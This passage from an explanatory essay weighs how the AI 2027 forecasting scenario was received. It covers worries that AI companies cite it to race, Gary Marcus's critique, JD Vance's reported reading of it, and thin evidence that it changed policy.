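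He was more worried that companies would use the scenario to raise money, or cite its Chinese rival as a reason to cut corners on safety. Marcus similarly calls such material practically marketing for the companies. Kokotajlo replies that they would find another excuse if AI 2027 didn't exist, and that the public can't steer away from a danger it hasn't heard of. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the scenario, and Kokotajlo admitted that the question keeps him up at night a bit.

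### Readers in Washington

The scenario's most powerful known reader is Vice President JD Vance, who wins the 2028 election in it. He reportedly read AI 2027 and mentioned its warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Futures Project*. Marcus thinks the scenario had a wider influence. As far as he can tell, the White House follows the lead of a group of popular podcasts that promoted the scenario and wouldn't let him reply. He also hears many of the scenario's talking points in Washington.

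This is weak evidence that policymakers used the scenario. Vance's interest in coordination suggests he took the story as a warning about the race with China, whereas the companies Kokotajlo worries about would use it as a reason to race harder. Neither account includes an example of a budget, order or negotiating position that an official changed because of the scenario. Officials may have heard the same arguments from the companies, whose chief executives were already predicting AGI within five years when AI 2027 came out.

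If AI 2027 persuaded a government to slow AI down, progress would fall further behind the scenario's dates. A grader who compared only the dates would count that delay as a forecasting error, even though the scenario had caused it.
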